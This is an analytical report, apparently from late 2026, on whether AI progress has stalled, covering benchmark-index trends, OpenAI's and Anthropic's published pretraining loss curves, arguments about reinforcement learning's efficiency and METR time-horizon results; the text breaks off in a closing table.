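The top ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, and the score of a single leading model is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. If the best models stopped improving today, the shortfall against the trend would exceed that uncertainty after 3/14 of a year, or about two and a half months. If growth instead slowed to 6 points a year, the shortfall would grow by 8 points a year and would exceed the uncertainty after 3/8 of a year, or four and a half months.

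Real delays would be longer, because models come out irregularly and scatter around the trend. Epoch AI publishes a band that allows for this scatter and should contain the next record nine times out of ten. Claude Fable 5 set its record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. If no model had beaten it, the bottom of the band would have passed that score on 17 September, after 100 days. If the best score had instead grown by 6 points a year from June, it would not have fallen below the band until mid-December, after about six months.

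On 1 September, no model had yet beaten Claude Fable 5 on the index, so the data were compatible with a complete stop in scaling. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

Simulations give similar delays. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* generated artificial scores in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and its detector usually identified the change within two or three months. Detection time depended most on noise, and was about four times as long when noise rose from half the normal level to four times that level. The detector raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. On the real data, it measured the 2024 speed-up as a factor of 1.95, just short of its threshold of 2. A slowdown would probably be harder to detect, since it would produce fewer new records.

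Confirming a change in the trend of METR's time horizon took longer still. *METR Time Horizons* says that METR's original 2025 report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, based on only six data points. METR confirmed the speed-up in an update in early 2026.

Telling a pause from a lasting plateau takes much longer than noticing that progress has slowed. A plateau lasts for years by definition, and its first six months look the same as a six-month pause. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the top score rose by only about 4 points in 15 months, which was within the uncertainty of GPT-4's score. The first models whose whole range of plausible scores lay above GPT-4's were o1-preview and o1-mini, released 18 months after it. For most of that time, an observer could reasonably have argued that progress had reached a plateau, but a new method then produced further gains.

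Knowing the cause of a pause would help predict how long it will last. If a company's next data centre is late, progress will probably resume when it opens. A quick recovery is less likely if several companies have used ten times the compute and gained nothing.

### What outsiders cannot see

The public has little of the information needed to make that distinction, and the largest gap is training compute. Epoch AI's table lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, marked as speculative, and has no figure for GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5. The firmer estimates are mostly for open models, which tend to be smaller. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

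Outsiders also lack losses from different developers measured on the same held-out data. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on text from its own codebase, which other companies cannot use to test theirs. Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a common measure, but admits that publishing it took some thought because it helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data.

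Results for unreleased models are even scarcer. METR has published a chart that includes some of Anthropic's unreleased models, but *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that METR could share almost none of the underlying data. dprkay redrew the chart with different trend lines and found that a one-off jump followed by a somewhat steeper slope fitted the points quite well. Outsiders would have just as much trouble checking a company's claim that its models had stalled.

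### Criteria to fix in advance

With seven signs to choose from, people can usually find one that supports what they already believe. If each sign had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in any year, at least one would give a false alarm in about 30% of years. Observers can protect themselves by deciding beforehand what they will count as a stop. A reasonable set of criteria would be:

1. Progress has slowed if the best ECI score stays below the 90% band of a trend line fixed today for six months, during which at least two leading developers release major models.
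2. The ECI counts as evidence only while it includes several carefully checked benchmarks on which the best model scores below about 70%.
3. Capability has plateaued if the best score rises by less than 3 points in two years, and independent auditors find no unreleased model more than 3 points ahead.
4. The plateau is a failure of scaling if developers increased training compute at least tenfold in those two years, and their models had higher losses than they had predicted before training.
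5. A new model that beats the old record by more than 3 points ends the plateau.

The thresholds are judgement calls, but they have reasons behind them. A rise of less than 3 points in two years is under 1.5 points a year, about a tenth of the recent rate. Two years is also longer than the 18 months it took a model to clearly surpass GPT-4. The compute requirement distinguishes a scaling law that has failed from one that companies could not afford to test.

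Anyone can already use public scores to apply the criteria for a slowdown. Developers would have to provide the audits, compute figures and predicted losses, and these would be most useful if developers agreed to provide them before anyone suspected a stall.

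## Whether pretraining has flattened

Pretraining at OpenAI did flatten for a while. Its models' pretraining loss hardly moved between March 2023 and December 2025, then began to fall quickly in early 2026. Outsiders could not see this until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the loss of 13 of OpenAI's models. By then, critics had been saying for more than four years that AI was hitting a wall, and these figures let us check that claim.

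### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The table gives some of the results. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 |
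| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

A log-perplexity of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and 0.761 means about 47%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still close to GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase dates the recovery to the next model, GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which was more than a year older.

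The flat stretch contains fewer separate pretraining runs than it seems to. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, probably because OpenAI built all three on the same base model or close relatives, and improved o1 and o3 through reinforcement learning. If so, a chart ordered by release date shows roughly the same base model three times. GPT-4.5 was the only clearly larger pretraining run in the period, and its loss was lower.

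### The record of "wall" claims

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in Nautilus magazine, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, the method behind all of today's language models. Marcus argued that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law did for chips. He also argued that the measures that improved with scale did not capture real comprehension. He thought the field might already be approaching diminishing returns, and he wanted developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

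Marcus's timing was unlucky, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 five months later. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the company reduced it in total over the following two and a half years. Marcus was right about some other things. GPT-4 still made up facts, and models now routinely write and run programs to get exact answers, which is a step towards the mixture he recommended. Some people in the industry also share his complaint that the measures don't capture what matters. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper started the enthusiasm for scaling laws, now argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable.

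The claims of November 2024 were narrower and better informed. Besides the Bloomberg report on three developers, The Information reported that OpenAI staff had found that the company's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

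OpenAI's loss had fallen by less than 0.01 in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the people who said pretraining was producing little were right about OpenAI. But Altman was right about AI as a whole, since a month later OpenAI announced o3, which did far better on hard problems with almost the same loss.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model, cost far more to use than GPT-4o, and scored below the smaller o1 on many reasoning tests. Marcus and other critics took it as proof that adding data and compute had stopped working. OpenAI withdrew the model from its API within five months.

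The loss figures allow a rough check on whether GPT-4.5 fell short of what a scaling law would predict. OpenAI's unreleased model has reached a loss of 0.732 on this code, so the irreducible loss must be lower than that, and GPT-4's reducible loss must have been at least 0.18. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. With the exponent published for Chinchilla, that increase would remove about 30% of the reducible loss, or at least 0.053. GPT-4.5's loss was only about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. This is weak evidence of a shortfall, because the exponent may be different for code and Karpathy's figure is approximate, but it fits the reports that OpenAI had hoped for more.

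The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 renewed the debate over whether pretraining had flattened. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" He argued that companies had stopped getting large gains from bigger models and had turned to refining existing ones after pretraining, and he thought progress would likely be gradual from then on. His account of pretraining was accurate for OpenAI. But GPT-5 was a poor test of whether a larger model would be better because, by Epoch AI's estimate, it took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

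Newport's forecast held for about half a year. The critics of 2024 and 2025 were right that OpenAI's pretraining was producing little, and some noticed long before the company published anything. Those who took the stall to be permanent, or assumed that capability had stalled too, were wrong. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's pretraining stall.

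### The break in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham published their analysis for METR. They left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines to the losses, joined at the date that best fit the data, which was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The acceleration is much more certain than the factor of seven. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The ratio is unstable because the earlier slope is close to zero. If the loss had fallen by 0.032 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about 5, and if it had fallen by 0.012, 13. Much of the earlier slope also comes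 from the step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by only about 0.004 a year.

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the new rate lasts, then starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, a released model would reach 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

Capability has not sped up to match. Neither the ECI nor a similar index that METR maintains shows a break in early 2026. This is odd if loss measures something close to intelligence, as Pachocki believes. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example in a long chain of reasoning. A model that gets better at this will do better on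 benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better than before. The two indices reflect this kind of progress as well as better text prediction, which is all that loss measures, because they allow models to use as many output tokens as they need.

On this account, OpenAI's models improved from 2024 to 2025 mainly by using their tokens better, and more of the improvement in 2026 came from the base model. Overall capability could then have grown steadily even as the main source of improvement changed. The explanation is plausible but new, and METR published it as a research note, a format that gets less review than its reports. If it is right, the decline in loss can speed up sevenfold without capability growing any faster, so METR's two lines are not a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

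### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. This makes each score less certain, but it matters less when comparing models, because all of them were tested on the same text. If the set happens to contain some unusually predictable files, they lower every model's loss.

Repeated use of the dataset creates a less obvious risk. OpenAI calls it its current main evaluation dataset, so its researchers may well use the score to choose between training recipes. Over time they would tend to pick recipes that suit this particular text, even though no model trains on it. This is more likely to happen by accident when the dataset is small. Some of the improvement would then not carry over to other text.

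Another doubt concerns tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to another with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same file into 950, a model that predicts the file equally well has the same total but an average of 0.96, which looks worse only because each token contains more text.

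An uncorrected switch like this would have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the stall may have been later or less complete than it looks on the chart. It could not have caused the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. One of his criticisms is that the test consists of code. Developers have put more and more code into their training data, so newer models might have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at predicting other text. Models with more recent training data also have an advantage because they are more likely to have seen the software libraries that OpenAI's programmers now use.

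Ivanov has the best available reply. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used three mixtures of text (web, code and miscellaneous), each combining three datasets newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted the losses so that the choice of tokenizer would not affect them. Models that did well on one mixture strongly tended to do well on the others, and his estimate of how fast capability grows at a fixed loss hardly changed when he switched from code to web text.

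This makes it less likely that code gave a badly distorted picture. But Ivanov had no access to OpenAI's models, whose mix of training data could have changed more abruptly than that of open models. He also found that individual datasets agreed less closely than the mixtures did, and OpenAI's test uses a single codebase. OpenAI could settle the matter most simply by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose written after the newest model's training cutoff.

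Even if much of the recent fall in loss is an artefact, some of the improvement is probably real. The loss fell by 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a step that almost everyone who used both models regarded as a major advance. If half of the recent fall were spurious, the remaining 0.07 would still be nearly as large as that earlier step.

### A backlog or a new trend

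Raschka reads the data as showing that pretraining never plateaued, but without figures for training compute, readers can't tell from the chart whether the gains came from better methods or more compute. If OpenAI's loss fell in 2026 because it used thirty times the compute, the older scaling law may still hold. If it used about the same compute, its data or methods must have improved a great deal, and that law would no longer describe its models.

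gw argues that most of the 2026 fall is a backlog arriving at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date is close to the break in METR's chart. In gw's reconstruction, OpenAI first fixed whatever had been wrong with its pretraining. It then applied two years' worth of ordinary research improvements, and after that it used computing capacity that it had acquired in the meantime but had not put into a large run. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so the five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for several larger runs, possibly overlapping.

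gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis, which any more exciting explanation has to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. This is a fair demand. The account relies mostly on public statements and needs no new discovery about pretraining. It also explains why the curve was so flat beforehand, which a theory of sudden acceleration does not.

It can also be tested, because a backlog runs out and the loss should soon start falling more slowly. One guess at the later rate is the average over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, when the loss fell by 0.15 in 44 months, or about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice the rate METR found before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it. At that rate, a log-perplexity of 0.70 would be about a year and a half away.

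There is no sign of a slowdown yet in the unreleased model. Its loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a little over two months of progress at the fast rate. If OpenAI releases it, or something equally good, by early February 2027, the fast rate will have held for a full year. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Another one that soon would be hard to explain as the remains of an old backlog.

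### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan released on 4 December, are a partial check on whether OpenAI's experience was typical. The values below come from 机器之心's report.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
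| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers are about a third the size of OpenAI's, but this does not mean Anthropic's models are better at prediction. The two companies tested on different text, and some text is easier to predict. Any model would have a lower loss on log files or standard legal clauses than on poetry. A difference in tokenizers would also change the averages. Comparing percentage falls does not solve the problem, because the part of the loss that no model could remove is unknown for both tests. It could make up most of one total and little of the other, so only the shape of each curve over time is informative.

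While OpenAI's loss stayed nearly level between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's fell from 0.313 to 0.279. Three successive Sonnet models then had the same loss over eight months, perhaps because they shared a base model. By April 2026, Anthropic's loss had fallen by another 0.029.

The values 机器之心 reports for Anthropic support a milder description than its own, which is that the curve turns sharply downward in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.031 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, one and a half times as fast. Counting the unreleased November model raises the later rate to 0.043, about double the earlier one, though this mixes models that the public has waited for with one that it hasn't. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR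 suggests this is partly because Anthropic kept improving in the years before and so had less to catch up on. That explanation fits gw's account of OpenAI well.

Anthropic also provided some of the compute information missing from OpenAI's chart. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. That is below most outside estimates for GPT-4.5. If McCandlish is right, Anthropic reduced its loss mainly through better data and methods, and its curve is weak evidence of what happens when a developer keeps the method fixed and multiplies the compute.

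So pretraining can keep improving even if adding compute to the same recipe now yields less. Anyone relying on a limit needs the gains from both better recipes and more compute to stop. The published losses show that pretraining had not flattened at these two companies in 2026, but without compute figures for each model, we can't tell how steeply loss still falls with compute alone.

### What a stall is evidence of

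OpenAI's pretraining made almost no progress for nearly three years before improving again. Of the explanations people offered during the stall, only one would have supported the hope for a natural limit, namely that pretraining itself was running out, for instance because developers had used up the good text. Such a limit should have affected every developer at about the same level of technology. Anthropic's progress in 2023 and 2024 counts against this, although Anthropic may have started from further behind. OpenAI's own recovery is stronger evidence. The company had been stuck at a log-perplexity of 0.90, but one of its models has now reached 0.73 on the same code, so the stall was not caused by a limit on what pretraining could do.

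The episode shows why the next flat stretch should be interpreted carefully. In late 2025, someone with access to OpenAI's full loss data would have seen hardly any progress for more than two and a half years, longer than the two years most people would accept as a plateau. They still could not have concluded that the scaling law had failed, because OpenAI had made few serious attempts to test it.

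A future flat stretch could also be deliberate. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If several developers did this for longer, published losses would level off as they would at a natural limit, but they could start falling again once the developers resumed pretraining.

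The recovery deserves the same caution. It is less than a year old, it is dramatic at only one company, and a backlog may explain most of it. It doesn't guarantee that loss will keep falling at 0.156 a year, or that another stall won't follow. Someone who thought in 2024 that the gains from pretraining would eventually run out can still think so, but they have lost their best example of it happening, and any limit they now propose has to lie beyond the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already have.

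## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's models improved greatly while their pretraining loss barely changed. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but Epoch AI's current table scores GPT-4o at 129 on the ECI and o3, released eleven months later, at 147. An 18-point gain would take three years at 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning. The scores Lorica gives for the two models are even further apart.

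OpenAI tried the older approach in the same period with GPT-4.5, a much larger pretraining run. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scores 138 on the ECI, nine points below o3. o3's main advantages were large-scale reinforcement learning and much longer reasoning before each answer. A limit on pretraining would therefore not stop AI progress unless the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also ran out. Toby Ord has argued in detail that they soon will.

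### How a model improves at the same loss

Suppose a developer has a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes 16 solutions, and a checking program compares each final answer with the right one, so nobody has to write out a good solution for the model to copy. If four are correct, the training algorithm makes the tokens in those four more likely and the tokens in the other twelve less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working. For programming, the checker runs the code against a set of tests.

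These habits use tokens. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has to split a long calculation into steps. For example, it has very little computation to work with if it must give the product of two four-digit numbers immediately, but writing out the partial products first makes each step easy.

Pretraining loss captures almost none of these gains, because it measures how well the base model predicts each token of existing text without reasoning first. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has described the same pattern at his company, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed the loss.

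Open models give cleaner evidence because their developers say which base model they started from. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month later. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1 at 140. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model. The version that reasons at length scores 145, and the other scores 139. Each gain equals about a year of progress at the earlier rate.

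According to Ord's analysis, reinforcement learning improved the first reasoning models mostly by teaching them to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long as before. It also made answers somewhat better at a fixed length. A developer pays for training once, but pays for the extra tokens of longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

### The trends since 2024

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI checked whether the speed-up in the ECI, to 14 points a year since September 2024, also appears on other measures. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had accelerated on the first three, where the data were best fitted by separate lines for models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models started higher and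 climbed two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best.

The cause is less certain than the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that longer answers, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens arrived within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects. The timing also doesn't quite fit reasoning as the cause. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth in time horizons to February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview, and several models without built-in reasoning fit the faster trend. Its author still leans towards reasoning as the explanation, though something else may have helped at the start.

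Time horizons have grown much faster in percentage terms than the ECI has in points. The first three values below are from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the rest are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4.9 h |
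| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 5.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |

The time horizon grew nearly eightfold in under ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, or about one doubling every 3.3 months. This rate is rough because METR revised its tasks in between and the Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

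GPT-5's time horizon was only 25 minutes when measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, according to tdo. METR warns that some work is only worth automating at success rates above 98%, and that doubling the time horizon does not double automation.

The evidence for models later than Opus 4.6 is less numerical. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, although the results looked roughly on trend. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on an exercise in training a small language model quickly.

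METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement.

### Ord's case that this route is expensive

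Ord's argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. In the first, a hundredfold increase in inference compute, which let the finished model reason for longer, raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Ord found similar gains for other models and benchmarks. In the second, a hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%.

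The second line has about half the slope of the first, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. Moving from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord compares this with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the last. Earlier estimates suggest matching the gain from one such step with inference alone takes about 1,000 times the tokens. Reinforcement learning has half the slope of inference scaling, so it would need about 1,000,000 times the compute.

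Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. This was possible because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of training. The table shows how total training compute changes as reinforcement learning grows tenfold at a time, with pretraining fixed at 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in total |
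|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Moving from the first row to the second takes 9% more compute, while moving from the third to the fourth takes 450% more, and Ord expects the same gain from each. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it had already reached the third row. Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind, and that after one more tenfold increase, further growth would require far more compute. Another millionfold increase in compute is out of reach.

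The slopes are the weakest part of this calculation. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale, and the evidence on reinforcement learning comes mainly from one company's results on one kind of mathematics problem. The calculation also assumes that the method stays the same. If a developer finds a way to get the same benefit from a tenth of the compute, it can advance one row in the table without using more compute.

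People also disagree about how much recent progress depended on spending more per answer. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that unsustainable spending probably doesn't explain most of it. A commenter there proposed comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double. If the cost of running a model on METR's tasks doubles more slowly than the horizon, models are getting cheaper relative to the people who could do the same work.

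Expensive reasoning would limit how widely people use an ability more than whether it exists. If an answer costs $1, an answer that uses a hundred times as much reasoning costs $100. That is too much for a customer-service chatbot, but not for someone who needs a single way into a bank's network.

### One bit per attempt

Ord argues that the returns are poor because reinforcement learning gives a model very little information to learn from. His paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) measures this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

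GPT-4 chose each token from about 100,000 possibilities, so in pretraining the correct token can carry up to about 16 bits of information. Most of that is predictable once the model knows some language, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of training. OpenAI's published figures suggest a lower number for code, since a loss of 0.904 equals 1.3 bits.

In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then find out only whether its answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

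−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when p is 50%. At 10% it is 0.47, and at 1% it is 0.08, because a failure that everyone expected teaches the model almost nothing. So even at the ideal difficulty the model gets 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than Ord's figure for pretraining. On longer tasks the ratio is worse. To succeed half the time on METR tasks that take a person an hour and a half, o3 might write a million tokens, and the ratio is then in the millions. A model that learned from month-long projects in this way would get one bit a month.

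Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less from either method. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. Some bits are also more useful than others. A model learns little from the many bits in the exact wording of a careless internet comment, whereas learning that an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant.

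That last point may explain much of the success of reinforcement learning. A habit like testing a program before handing it in takes few bits to describe and helps with almost every programming job. The model can already write tests after pretraining, so reinforcement learning only has to make it do so more often. If this is mostly what reinforcement learning does, a small amount of information could bring large gains until the model has picked up the habits that are easy to find.

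The argument also implies that the two stages of training depend on each other. A model that never solves a problem learns nothing from attempting it. A better base model will solve some problems that the previous one always failed, and reinforcement learning can then improve its performance on them.

### Why mathematics and programming gained most

Ord guesses that reinforcement learning improves a narrower range of abilities than pretraining does because it gives a model so little information. It has produced superhuman players of Go and of Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made an agent worse at learning another, and a program that was superhuman at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining teaches a model something about every subject people write about. Ord therefore expected later models to improve most on the tasks that developers chose to train on, and to surprise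 people with new abilities elsewhere less often than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

Developers have mostly applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming, because a program can check an answer or run a set of tests in seconds, millions of times, with no human involved. Companies also want models that program better, since they sell coding agents and use them in their own research. Training a model to choose promising research directions is much harder, because people may not know for a year whether a choice was good, and may disagree even then.

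The evidence for this unevenness is fairly good. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming. WeirdML V2 also tests programming, but it gives the model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained models for. This suggests the gains may be narrow even within programming. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

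METR's results on its new open-ended tasks also fit this pattern. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

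*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. The estimates extend beyond anything METR has measured, so extrapolation error may explain some of the gap. But the gap is large, and it is in the direction one would expect if models have improved most at tidy tasks with automatic checks.

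Benchmarks probably exaggerate general progress for the same reason. Their designers want tests that a program can grade, and tasks of that kind also suit reinforcement learning. An index built from such tests will therefore rise faster than a model's average performance across all tasks. This offers only limited reassurance that AI will stop short of danger, because a program can also check whether a model has broken into a computer.

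### Has growth slowed as predicted?

If these gains came from expanding reinforcement learning from almost nothing, they should shrink once it uses about as much compute as pretraining. Several people predicted this. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written after the release of Grok 4, suggested that the recent acceleration was a one-time effect that would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Ord expected AI progress from scaling compute to slow because pretraining had also stalled. In early 2026, another forecaster predicted that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would begin to slow that year and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027.

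The best scores show no slowdown yet. The top ECI score in Epoch AI's table rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after Grok 4 had supposedly reached parity. Some forecasts for 2026 soon turned out too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher who had made predictions for the year on 14 January thought by the following month that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative.

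METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Epoch AI's public data show a similar acceleration. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 a year from there to Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers can only partly check this finding.

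METR thinks AI's help with AI research probably drove much of this acceleration. nostalgebraist's more mundane explanation is that Anthropic later got the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's boost should also fade as its reinforcement learning catches up with its pretraining, and the slowdown Ord expected may only be delayed at Anthropic.

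OpenAI's models are a better test, because the company had been using large-scale reinforcement learning for longer and we know roughly what happened to the models' loss. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's main models.

| Step | Length | Pretraining loss | ECI gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 months | unchanged | 13.9 | 23 |
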